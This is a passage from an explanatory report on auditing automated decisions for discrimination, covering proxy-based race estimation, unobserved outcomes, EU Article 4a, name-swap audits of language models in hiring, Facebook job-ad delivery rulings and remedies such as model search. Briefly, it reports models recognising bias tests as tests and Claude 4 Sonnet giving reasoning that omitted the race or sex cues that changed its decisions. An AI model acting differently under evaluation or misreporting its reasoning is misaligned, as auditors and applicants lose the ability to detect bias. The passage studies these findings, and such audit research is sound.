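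Both kinds of distortion appear in real data. Chen and colleagues compared race estimated from location with self-reported race in about 17 million US mortgage applications. Hard labels overstated the approval gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weights understated them. Raising the threshold for assigning a label made the overstatement worse. At a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the auditor would have had to leave out 63% of applicants, and those who remained lived mostly in segregated areas.

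Xin and colleagues matched their voters to average car insurance premiums. With hard labels, the measured gap between Black and White voters rose from $2.66 to $3.42 a month, and the Hispanic gap fell from $3.55 to $3.32. The premiums varied only with postcode, age and sex, so the study resembles the case of the lender that decides by area and can't show how the method performs when an insurer treats neighbours differently.

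These errors have legal consequences. The US consumer finance regulator used BISG to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank in 2013 over car loan pricing, and critics disputed whether such estimates were reliable enough for that use. Xin and colleagues recommend treating a test based on estimated race as a diagnostic tool, which seems right. A large estimated gap justifies obtaining better data, but finding only a small gap doesn't justify ending the investigation.

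### What the data can prove without assumptions

Kallus and colleagues proved that surnames and addresses generally cannot determine a disparity, however many records the auditor has. They can only set limits on it. If a share p of an area's people belong to group A and the lender approves a share q of them all, the share who are both in A and approved lies between:

max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q)

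From addresses alone, the auditor can't tell that the lender who approves everyone in A and nobody in B favours A. The rich area has 70 people from A and 30 from B, and the lender approves 70 people there. At most 30 of those approvals went to B, so between 40 and 70 went to A. The poor area has 30 people from A and 70 from B, and the lender approves 30 people, so between 0 and 30 of those approvals went to A. In total, A received between 40 and 100 of the 100 approvals, and B received the rest. Each group has 100 members, so A's approval rate minus B's could be anything from −20 points, which would slightly favour B, to 100 points.

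Kallus and colleagues got similarly vague results when they used county and income to estimate race in 14,903 real mortgage applications. Every range was wide and included zero. Better proxies can settle the question. They also tested an algorithm that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, this time using genetic variants closely related to both race and the right dose as the proxy. For Asian patients, the whole range was on one side of zero, which showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who needed one.

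### Surveys, trusted third parties and encryption

An organisation can instead ask people which group they belong to. US lenders may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, provided that the answer doesn't affect the decision and the lender uses it only to check compliance. But people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 people in group A and 200 of 500 in group B, a gap of 20 points. It then surveys all the applicants, and half of them answer in every category except refused applicants in group B, of whom only a quarter answer. Among those who answer, the approval rates are 60% and 57%, a gap of about 3 points. Asking before the decision avoids this particular problem, because applicants don't yet know the result.

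An organisation can avoid holding the data itself by using a trusted third party. A lender, for example, sends its decisions to a body that already has reliable records of ethnicity, such as a statistics office. That body matches the people to its records, calculates the rates for each group and returns only a summary. Xin and colleagues point to UK government work in favour of such intermediaries. The accuracy of the result depends on whether the body matches people correctly and whether those it can't match are similar to the rest.

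Encrypted computation reduces the need to trust any one organisation. In one simple form, an applicant's phone records 1 if the applicant belongs to a group and 0 if not, then splits that number into two random numbers that add up to it. A 1 might become 6,412 and −6,411. The lender gets one number and an independent body gets the other. Each adds up its numbers for the approved applicants, and only the sum of the two totals reveals how many approved applicants belong to the group. The method fails if the two organisations secretly pool their numbers for individual applicants, and it doesn't address people who refuse to answer or answer falsely. Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that secure protocols for measuring disparities this way were lacking.

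For an organisation free to choose how it gets data on group, the best option is probably to ask every applicant before the decision and keep the answers from decision-makers. Linking applicants to a public body's records is better where response rates are low and the records are good. Estimating group from names is most useful for deciding where to look first.

### What EU law allows

European organisations often say that data protection law prevents them from testing for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, weakens that excuse. It adds Article 4a to the AI Act on "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

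The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For this wider group, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. In every case the use must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and the organisation must:

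- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit re-use by technical means and apply state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes;
- control and document access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data;
- keep other parties from receiving or accessing the data;
- delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
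- record why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Article 4a states that it creates no duty for the wider group to look for bias. Article 10 of the Act does require providers of high-risk systems to look for it, once the rules for their kind of system apply.

The ban on access by other parties appears to stop a deployer from sending applicants' ethnicity to an independent auditor, although the article doesn't specify whether a contractor working under the deployer's instructions counts as another party. If the deployer instead sent its decisions to a statistics office that already holds the ethnicity data, that data wouldn't have to be transferred. But the office would be neither provider nor deployer, so it would probably need a different legal basis. The deletion rule may also force an organisation to collect the data again for its next audit.

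Estimating ethnicity from surnames is unlikely to avoid these conditions, because an estimate about an identifiable person probably counts as sensitive data too. The research on estimation errors helps an organisation argue that it meets the necessity condition, because it shows why estimates may not be good enough to replace real data.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Even with perfect data on groups, a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which outcomes (the "labels") anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a judge who detains a defendant before trial, so nobody can see what that person would have done if released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns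 that accuracy measured on the observed cases can be overstated where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

Consider a lender with complete records of its own decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 270 |
| Refused | 400 | 700 |

An auditor can still calculate some measures without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5. Precision concerns only people who received loans, and it is 90% in both groups. But the true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves, so it also depends on how many rejected applicants were creditworthy. Calculated from the approved applicants alone, it is a meaningless 100% for both groups, because everyone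 in that sample got a loan.

If the auditor assumes nothing about the refused applicants, any number of them, from none to all, might have repaid. Group A's true positive rate is therefore between 57% (540/940) and 100% (540/540), and group B's is between 28% and 100%. These ranges overlap, so the auditor can't tell which group's creditworthy applicants are more likely to be approved.

A common response is to train a model on the approved applicants and use it to fill in the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this approach, which assumes that refused people would have behaved like approved people with the same recorded characteristics. If loan officers refused people because of something not in the file, such as an alarming answer in an interview, the model will overestimate how likely they were to repay.

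### Ways to recover some of the missing outcomes

The most reliable remedy is to accept some cases at random. Suppose the lender gives loans to a random tenth of the people it would have refused, 40 from group A and 70 from group B, and 70% of each group repay. The auditor can then estimate that 280 of A's refused applicants and 490 of B's were creditworthy, which gives true positive rates of 66% and 36%. With samples this small, the 70% estimate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points for group A and 11 for group B. The method assumes that the choice is random, that these borrowers get the same terms as others and that the lender waits long enough to see who repays.

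It also results in 33 bad loans, which hurt the borrowers as well as the lender, and no court should release dangerous defendants at random to improve its statistics. Inspections are an easier case, because the missing outcomes are for people nobody checked. Dutch officials could have checked a few hundred randomly chosen childcare applications that their system had approved automatically, to estimate how many mistakes the model missed. This would have taken some staff time and led to some needless checks.

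Where randomisation is unacceptable, differences between decision-makers can partly replace it. Suppose chance determines which of two loan officers handles each application, and each officer receives 1,000 applications from group A. The strict officer approves 600 people, of whom 540 repay, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 690 repay. The lenient officer's extra 200 loans produced 150 extra repayments, so about 75% of the people whom only the strict officer would refuse are creditworthy. This narrows the possible range for the strict officer's true positive rate from 57–100% to 61–78%. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 people whom both officers would refuse, because there is no repayment data for people like them.

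This calculation assumes that the officers receive similar applicants, that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, and that the officers affect repayment only by approving or refusing the loan. The second assumption fails if the officers look for different things, so that each approves some people the other would refuse. The third fails if the lenient officer also charges lower interest.

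An auditor who has neither random acceptances nor several decision-makers can still narrow the range with an explicit assumption. If between 50% and 90% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, group A's true positive rate is between 60% and 73% and group B's is between 30% and 44%, so the gap is at least 16 points. The auditor can also report how wrong the assumption would have to be for the gap to disappear. In this example, that happens only if A's refused applicants would have repaid 3.5 times as often as B's, such as 70% against 20%. Readers who know lending can judge whether that difference is credible.

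### When both kinds of data are missing

An auditor can reach some conclusions without knowing people's group membership or the missing outcomes. The auditor can check the model's inputs for a prohibited one, such as the citizenship factor in the Dutch model. The auditor can also publish each area's approval rate beside its ethnic composition, as long as nobody treats differences between areas as differences between people. With only the decisions and a proxy for group membership, the auditor can calculate upper and lower limits on the gap in selection rates. If both limits are on the same side of zero, a disparity exists.

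Error rates by group depend on both group and outcome, so the two uncertainties compound and the possible range will usually cover most of the scale. The auditor should say so and decline to give a single figure. Financial auditors in this situation issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that the evidence was insufficient to reach a conclusion. An organisation that receives one should not be able to advertise that it passed the audit. If the organisation could lawfully have asked applicants about their ethnicity, or checked some files at random, and chose not to, the report should list that choice as a finding and set a date for collecting the data.

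## Testing a system with controlled changes to its inputs

In a correspondence test, an auditor sends a system invented cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the results. The auditor chooses the ethnicity each case signals, and so doesn't need to find out any real applicant's ethnicity. The test also avoids the problem of unseen outcomes, because it measures only whether the signal changes the decision, not whether the decision was right.

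Social scientists have used such tests on human decision-makers for at least fifty years. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

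### Building matched cases

An employer would notice the same résumé under two different names, so field researchers use similar résumés and assign names to them at random. This way, neither group of names gets better résumés on average. Software usually has no memory of earlier submissions, so an auditor can submit the same résumé under both names. The auditor should still draw the names at random from a long list, so that one unusual name doesn't decide the result.

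Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how easily the inputs being compared can differ in more than the candidate's name. When they reworded the instructions in part of their test, Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the two groups' names were on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the gap fell to 0.01. They also asked language models to rank four candidates at a time, and being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. That is about twice the largest demographic effect in the same rankings, though the estimates are too imprecise to establish that position matters more. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could have mistaken this effect for racial bias.

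### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap, such as 51% against 49%, at the usual 5% significance level. With separate cases for each group, the number needed in each is:

n ≈ 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and d is the gap between them. The answer is 7.84 × 0.4998 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 cases per group and 19,600 decisions in all.

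Pairing lowers this number because a strong résumé usually succeeds under either name and a weak one usually fails. Only discordant pairs, in which the two versions get different decisions, carry information about the gap. If D is the share of pairs that are discordant, then:

number of pairs ≈ 2.8² × (D − d²) / d²

Gao and colleagues found that the two decisions differed in 5.8% of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. At that rate the auditor needs about 1,130 pairs, or 2,260 decisions. If the two decisions in a pair were no more alike than decisions about two unrelated people, they would differ in half the pairs, and the formula would again give about 9,800.

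McNemar's test, the standard test for paired decisions, checks whether the discordant pairs lean one way. Among GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,396 discordant pairs, the White name alone succeeded in 953 and the Black name alone in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and the test statistic is:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

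Auditors should report the number of discordant pairs, those in which the two versions received different decisions, as well as the gap. If the system favours one name in 60 of 1,000 pairs and the other name in another 60, the gap is zero even though the decision changed in 120 pairs. Some of those changes will be noise, because a language model can answer the same request differently. Auditors should therefore also submit identical copies and see how often the answers differ.

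Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, included such repeats when they had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under names from eight groups. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the sentence assessing the candidate varied with the name. This variation occurred mostly in a small number of extreme cases and didn't consistently favour any group. An audit that compared only group averages would probably miss it.

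### An early audit of language models in hiring

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The researchers used the 801 applications that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, by changing the name, title, pronouns and college. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband. The models then rated each version from 1 to 5.

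The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without this manipulation check, an auditor can't tell an unbiased model from one that failed to detect the intended race or sex.

The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. In further tests on GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the later journal version, suggests that the cause may be post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct its biases.

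### Why later audits disagree

Other audits have found bias in both directions, sometimes in the same model. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (An, Huang and colleagues, VoxDev, 2025) describes an audit in which five models scored about 361,000 résumés with random qualifications from 0 to 100. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, Black women's chances would rise by 1.7 percentage points and Black men's would fall by 1.4. With equal numbers of women and men, an auditor who compared only Black with White candidates would have found a gap of less than 0.1 points, because Black women's higher scores largely offset Black men's lower ones.

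Gao and colleagues gave 14 models pairs of invented profiles for real entry-level vacancies and asked whether each candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and men. The 13 newer models either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

In November 2026, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues published *Before a Human Reads the Name*, in which five models estimated salaries for 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. All five models gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

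All four teams tested a version of GPT-3.5. The model is long out of date, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on the test:

| Audit | Task | Sex favoured by GPT-3.5 | Race favoured by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate real teaching applications | Women | Black, Hispanic and Asian |
| VoxDev | Score invented résumés | Women | Black among women, White among men |
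| Gao and colleagues | Accept or reject invented profiles | Men | White |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men | Results varied between models |

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models. Their evidence for this is weak, because only one of their models dates from 2023 and other researchers had found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The task seems to matter at least as much as the model's age, although the teams may also have used different releases of GPT-3.5.

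The descriptive words in the résumés could also have contributed to the salary gap, because the male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a test on 300 résumés with the same descriptive words in both versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the instructions described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when the instructions described a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. Changing several cues at once makes a résumé more realistic, but the auditor then needs another experiment to find out which cue mattered.

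Details about the employer can also create a gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told every model not to discriminate, and the gaps were small when the prompts were simple. They then added a real company's name and location and a description of its culture. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then showed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Removing the language about diversity from the company description made little difference.

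Some earlier tests found the opposite. University of Washington researchers reported in 2024 that three models used to rank résumés favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. These figures measure how often the models preferred a group, not by how much, so they can't be compared directly with a callback gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.2).

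To check that the method could detect bias, the researchers planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They recovered 0.48 of a planted gap of 0.50 places, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. The study used only 12 basic profiles in each field and very short prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found little bias in that kind of setting.

An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit of a model, whatever the result. It has to test the model with its own instructions, job descriptions and typical applicants. It also has to repeat the test when the provider changes the model, because *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found a significantly different pattern of bias under the same model name a year later.

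### Checking a single decision

A rejected applicant wants to know whether bias affected one particular decision. A counterfactual check changes the protected information in that applicant's file, runs the system again and compares the scores:

shift = s(x) − s(x′)

Here s(x) is the actual score and s(x′) is the score after the change. Suppose the pass mark is 70. A woman scores 67, but would score 71 if her file gave her sex as male. Her shift is −4, and the change reverses her rejection. Another woman scores 45 and would score 53 after the same change. Her shift is −8, twice as large, but she would fail either way.

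Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes running this check on every decision and sending the largest shifts to human reviewers. On US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for a successful application, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, while choosing whom to review by group membership found 6%. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because Barach defines a harmed candidate as one whose rejection the same check would reverse. The result shows that the ranking saves reviewers time, but not that it finds every unfair decision.

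Switching only a protected attribute, such as sex, misses the influence of proxies. Suppose a hiring score does not use sex but deducts five points for a career break of more than a year, and 40% of women and 10% of men have had one. Women lose two points on average and men half a point, yet switching the sex field changes nobody's score. The auditor could switch the career break as well, but must then decide whether it is a legitimate consideration. Barach's method requires the same judgement, because it leaves features classed as "merit", such as education and weekly hours, unchanged. Correcting the decisions it flagged raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to parity.

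A language model can infer group membership in even more ways. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. They paired historically Black colleges with others of similar standing in the same city, such as Howard and Georgetown in Washington, D.C. The models favoured candidates with links to the historically Black colleges.

Auditors need to test a model with changed inputs even when it explains its decisions, because the explanation may omit what influenced them. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's apparent race or sex had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex. A single reversal may be random variation in the model's answers, so an auditor should run each version of a résumé several times before telling an applicant that bias changed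 the result.

### Testing who sees a job advert

An advertising platform's users are real people, so an outside auditor can't easily change their sex or race, but can change the advert and see who receives it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. They kept the target audience and budget the same, varied the text or picture, and used Facebook's figures for advertisers on who saw each advert. Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers had to estimate it.

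Keeping the budget constant is important because it can affect who sees an advert. The same advert reached an audience that was over 55% men on a very low budget and under 45% men on a high one, apparently because advertisers compete harder for women's attention. Even with the same targeting options, the team's adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% men, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% women.

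To test whether the skew arose only because Facebook learned from viewers' early reactions to each advert, such as clicks, the researchers used pictures that were over 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Delivery still differed significantly depending on the hidden picture, so Facebook's automated predictions must cause at least part of the skew.

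The campaign group Global Witness later ran adverts for real vacancies in six countries. The US broadcaster KVIA lists the countries as the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the audience for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

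These tests led to two rulings in 2025. On 18 February, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, which had examined the Dutch childcare checks, found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts in the Netherlands was prohibited indirect sex discrimination. The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explain the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The College accepted that Global Witness's research raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta, Facebook's owner, failed to rebut. It also held that Meta has a duty to monitor for and counteract stereotyping by its algorithm.

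On 10 October, France's Défenseur des Droits also found indirect discrimination, and Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Global Witness and two French women's groups brought the case, as Digital Watch reports in *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

Meta's published defence is not convincing. In a statement that MediaLaws quotes, the company pointed out that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. But Ali and colleagues found a skew even when the advertiser had targeted everyone equally, so a ban on targeting can't solve the problem. Meta also argued that the algorithm looks for the people most interested in an advert. That explains how the skew arises but doesn't justify it, because a woman who would make a good mechanic can't apply for a job she never hears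 about.

Because the tests vary the advert and not the viewer, they can't show whether the algorithm relies on sex itself or on interests associated with it. That matters less for indirect discrimination, which both bodies found. The tests also don't measure how many women missed a job as a result, and Ali and colleagues warn that their figures describe their own adverts, not job adverts in general.

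A court in Washington, D.C. called alleged racial segregation in Meta's education adverts "archetypal" discrimination, according to *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar* (Brody, 2025).

### Do names measure race or class?

A name can also suggest a person's education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues acknowledge. If a model marks down a typically Black name, it may be because the name suggests poverty. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group, which reduces the influence of any one name but doesn't remove a class association that most of the group's names share.

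An auditor could do better by varying class separately, using some White and Black names that people associate with poorer families and some that they associate with richer ones. If the gap between the two sets of White names is as large as the original racial gap, and the racial gap disappears among names of similar class, class is the more likely explanation.

Applicants denied an interview because of their names are harmed whether the cause was race or an impression of poverty, and neither is a qualification. The cause matters more for the legal claim and for choosing a remedy. Sex is easier to signal clearly than race, through pronouns or a title, but titles need care because "Mrs" also indicates that a woman is married.

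### Are invented cases realistic enough?

A model may behave differently if the request looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank one profile under four names, the models tied the candidates every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were concealing a preference. But a test in which every candidate ties gives no information about how the model would choose between real applicants.

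Vohra and Ravikiran solved this by giving the four candidates profiles of different quality. No single request looked like an audit, and when asked the open question, the models identified a fairness test only 2% of the time. Across the whole set of requests, each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position on the list, so the researchers could still isolate the effect of race.

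Real applications make even better test cases. An employer can take last year's files, remove identifying details, and run matched versions through the software and instructions it uses for live applicants. An outsider without that access has to guess at the instructions, which is a serious weakness given how much the company description changed Karvonen and Marks's results.

### Equal treatment in a test and unequal outcomes in use

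The US health care algorithm and the Dutch rule on large childcare benefits would both have passed a test that changed only a person's race or origin, even though their effects were unequal. A correspondence test can reveal disparate treatment, but it can miss disparate impact almost entirely because it holds constant the other ways in which real groups differ.

Gaebler and colleagues found evidence of this problem in their teaching applications. Removing names and pronouns had little effect on the differences in selection rates between groups of actual applicants, and the models could still infer race and sex accurately from the remaining text. An employer that hides names and then passes a name-switching test therefore has very little evidence that its system is unbiased. It still needs to compare selection rates among its actual applicants and, where they differ, find out which parts of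 the application are responsible and whether the job justifies using them.

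## Reducing a disparity and choosing between models

A disparity can arise at any stage from the choice of target to the final decision, and fixing the wrong stage may not reduce it. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% of those from group B, an impact ratio of 0.70. The checks in this table would help the lender find the cause.

| Possible source | Check | Result that points to it |
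|---|---|---|
| A later step | Compare the model's recommendations with the final decisions | The model recommends 58% of A and 55% of B, but staff refuse more of B |
| The threshold | Recalculate approval rates at nearby cut-offs | A slightly lower cut-off raises the ratio to 0.80 |
| The target | Compare people with the same score on a better measure of what matters | One group is worse off at the same score, as in the US health care algorithm |
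| The data | Ask reviewers who don't know applicants' groups to relabel a sample of old cases | They overturn more of the labels for one group |
| A proxy | Retrain without the suspect variable | The gap shrinks, but predictions within each group are about as good as before |

Several causes can operate at once, so the lender should complete the other checks even after finding one. If none of these causes explains the gap, the groups may really differ in how often they repay. The lender should still ask whether another model would serve its purpose with a smaller gap.

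Some lenders stop before that point. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders test for discrimination. One lawyer's institution compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't make the difference worse. This test shows that the predictions are consistent with past defaults, but it doesn't show that the lender needs the disparity.

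A model can approve a group less often than others and still treat that group unusually leniently, so a gap in approvals doesn't show which group the model favours. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found that loans to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other racial groups, which suggests that the algorithm favoured Black borrowers. Average profit is an imperfect test, because it includes borrowers far from the cut-off.

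### Remedies and their costs

When the target is the problem, changing it is usually the best remedy, because the other methods only compensate for its flaws. This takes time and money, since the organisation may have to collect new data and validate a new model. If staff cause the gap after the model makes its recommendation, retraining will not help, and the organisation needs clearer rules for overriding the model.

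Reweighting changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose investigators marked 300 of 500 past cases in group A as suspicious, but only 200 of 500 in group B. If suspicion had nothing to do with group, each would have 250. The usual weight is the expected number divided by the actual one:

weight = (share in the group × share with the label) / share with both

A suspicious case from group A gets a weight of 250/300, or 0.83, and one from group B gets 250/200, or 1.25. For cases the investigators cleared, the weights are the other way round. The weighted groups have the same base rate, so variables that stand in for group are less useful to the model. If the original difference was real, however, the model is trained on false base rates and its predictions get worse.

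Constrained training adds the disparity to the quantity that the software tries to minimise:

total penalty = prediction error + λ × disparity

Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 12 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 10.5% and a gap of 6 points. The penalty is the error rate plus λ times the gap. If λ is 0.05, the penalties are 10.6 and 10.8, so the software selects the first model. If λ is 0.1, they are 11.2 and 11.1, so it selects the second. Choosing λ is therefore a value judgement about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. A related technique, adversarial debiasing, uses a second model to detect disparities in the first, which is trained to reduce them.

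The lender can change the threshold without retraining the model. If a lower cut-off for everyone raises the approval rates to 75% and 60%, the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.80, but the lender takes on riskier borrowers. Lowering the cut-off only for group B can equalise the approval rates, but two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

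### When the remedy uses a protected characteristic

US credit law generally prohibits using a protected characteristic, or a close proxy for one, as a variable in a lending model, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), a law firm's report on one lender. However, a lender may consider age in an older applicant's favour, and in 2024 the rules explicitly allowed "special purpose credit programs" for disadvantaged groups, which could require participants to share a characteristic such as race.

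The legal risk is lowest when an organisation uses group data only to compare finished models, because every applicant faces the same rule. It is highest when an applicant's own race changes the score or the cut-off. Reweighting and constrained training are harder to classify because they use race to build the model but not to apply it. In the European Union, Article 4a of the AI Act permits some use of ethnic data to correct bias, but that permission doesn't by itself make it lawful to judge ethnic groups by different standards.

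Many US lenders respond by keeping race out of model development. Black and colleagues found that developers often cannot see demographic data or even the results of disparity tests. One engineer described developers being told to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Another institution lets developers use an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because someone who ran it 150 times could in effect work out the demographic information. These precautions reduce the legal risk of using race in model development, but they make it harder to address the legal risk of disparities in the model's decisions.

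### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a model or rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. In US law, a plaintiff can win a disparate impact case by proving that such an alternative exists, even if the current practice is a business necessity. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that finding one usually requires the trained model or much of its training data, which an outsider rarely has. It is therefore sensible for the law to require developers and deployers to make a reasonable search themselves, as *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) proposes.

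Such a search can work because training involves random choices, such as which records to use and in what order. Two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about four million small models on public credit, employment and mortgage data. Among models of the same type trained for the same task, the highest and lowest disparity often differed by about 20%, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5%.

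A developer could go on training models forever, so Hays and colleagues worked out when to stop. The expected gain from one more model is:

chance that it beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

The developer should stop when the expected reduction in disparity from training one more model falls below the cost of training it divided by the value of a one-unit reduction. If all the models come from the same random process, the 61st has a 1 in 61 chance of being the best yet. If a new best model typically narrows the gap by one percentage point, the expected gain is about 0.016 points. This is consistent with the experiments, where gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. The researchers' algorithm calculates an upper limit on the remaining gain, which a company could show to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

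The best of 60 models will rank first partly because of luck in the test data, so the developer should measure its disparity again on fresh data. The experiments used only 3,000 records at a time, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on larger datasets to vary less, which would leave less to gain from retraining. A developer can widen the search by comparing different types of model, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends, or by changing the inputs.

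It is unclear how often an organisation can make a model fairer without making it less accurate. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists. Relman Colfax, which has tested real lending models, reports that the alternatives often perform worse because developers have already tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure. Relman Colfax's experience is probably the better guide for a large lender with a carefully tuned model, so such a lender's choice of model depends a lot on how much accuracy it will give up.

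Many lenders will give up almost no performance to reduce a disparity. Most of the people who described their methods to Black and colleagues relied on "drop-one" analysis, removing one input at a time and retraining the model. This can miss a disparity that two overlapping inputs produce together, since removing either leaves the other in place. A few described training thousands of models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. One participant had worked with modellers who argued that a change of 0.000001 in a common accuracy measure was meaningful. Another objected that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet reject much smaller losses when trying to reduce a disparity. That objection seems right, and it suggests that lenders should accept the same loss for both purposes.

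### The Upstart monitorship

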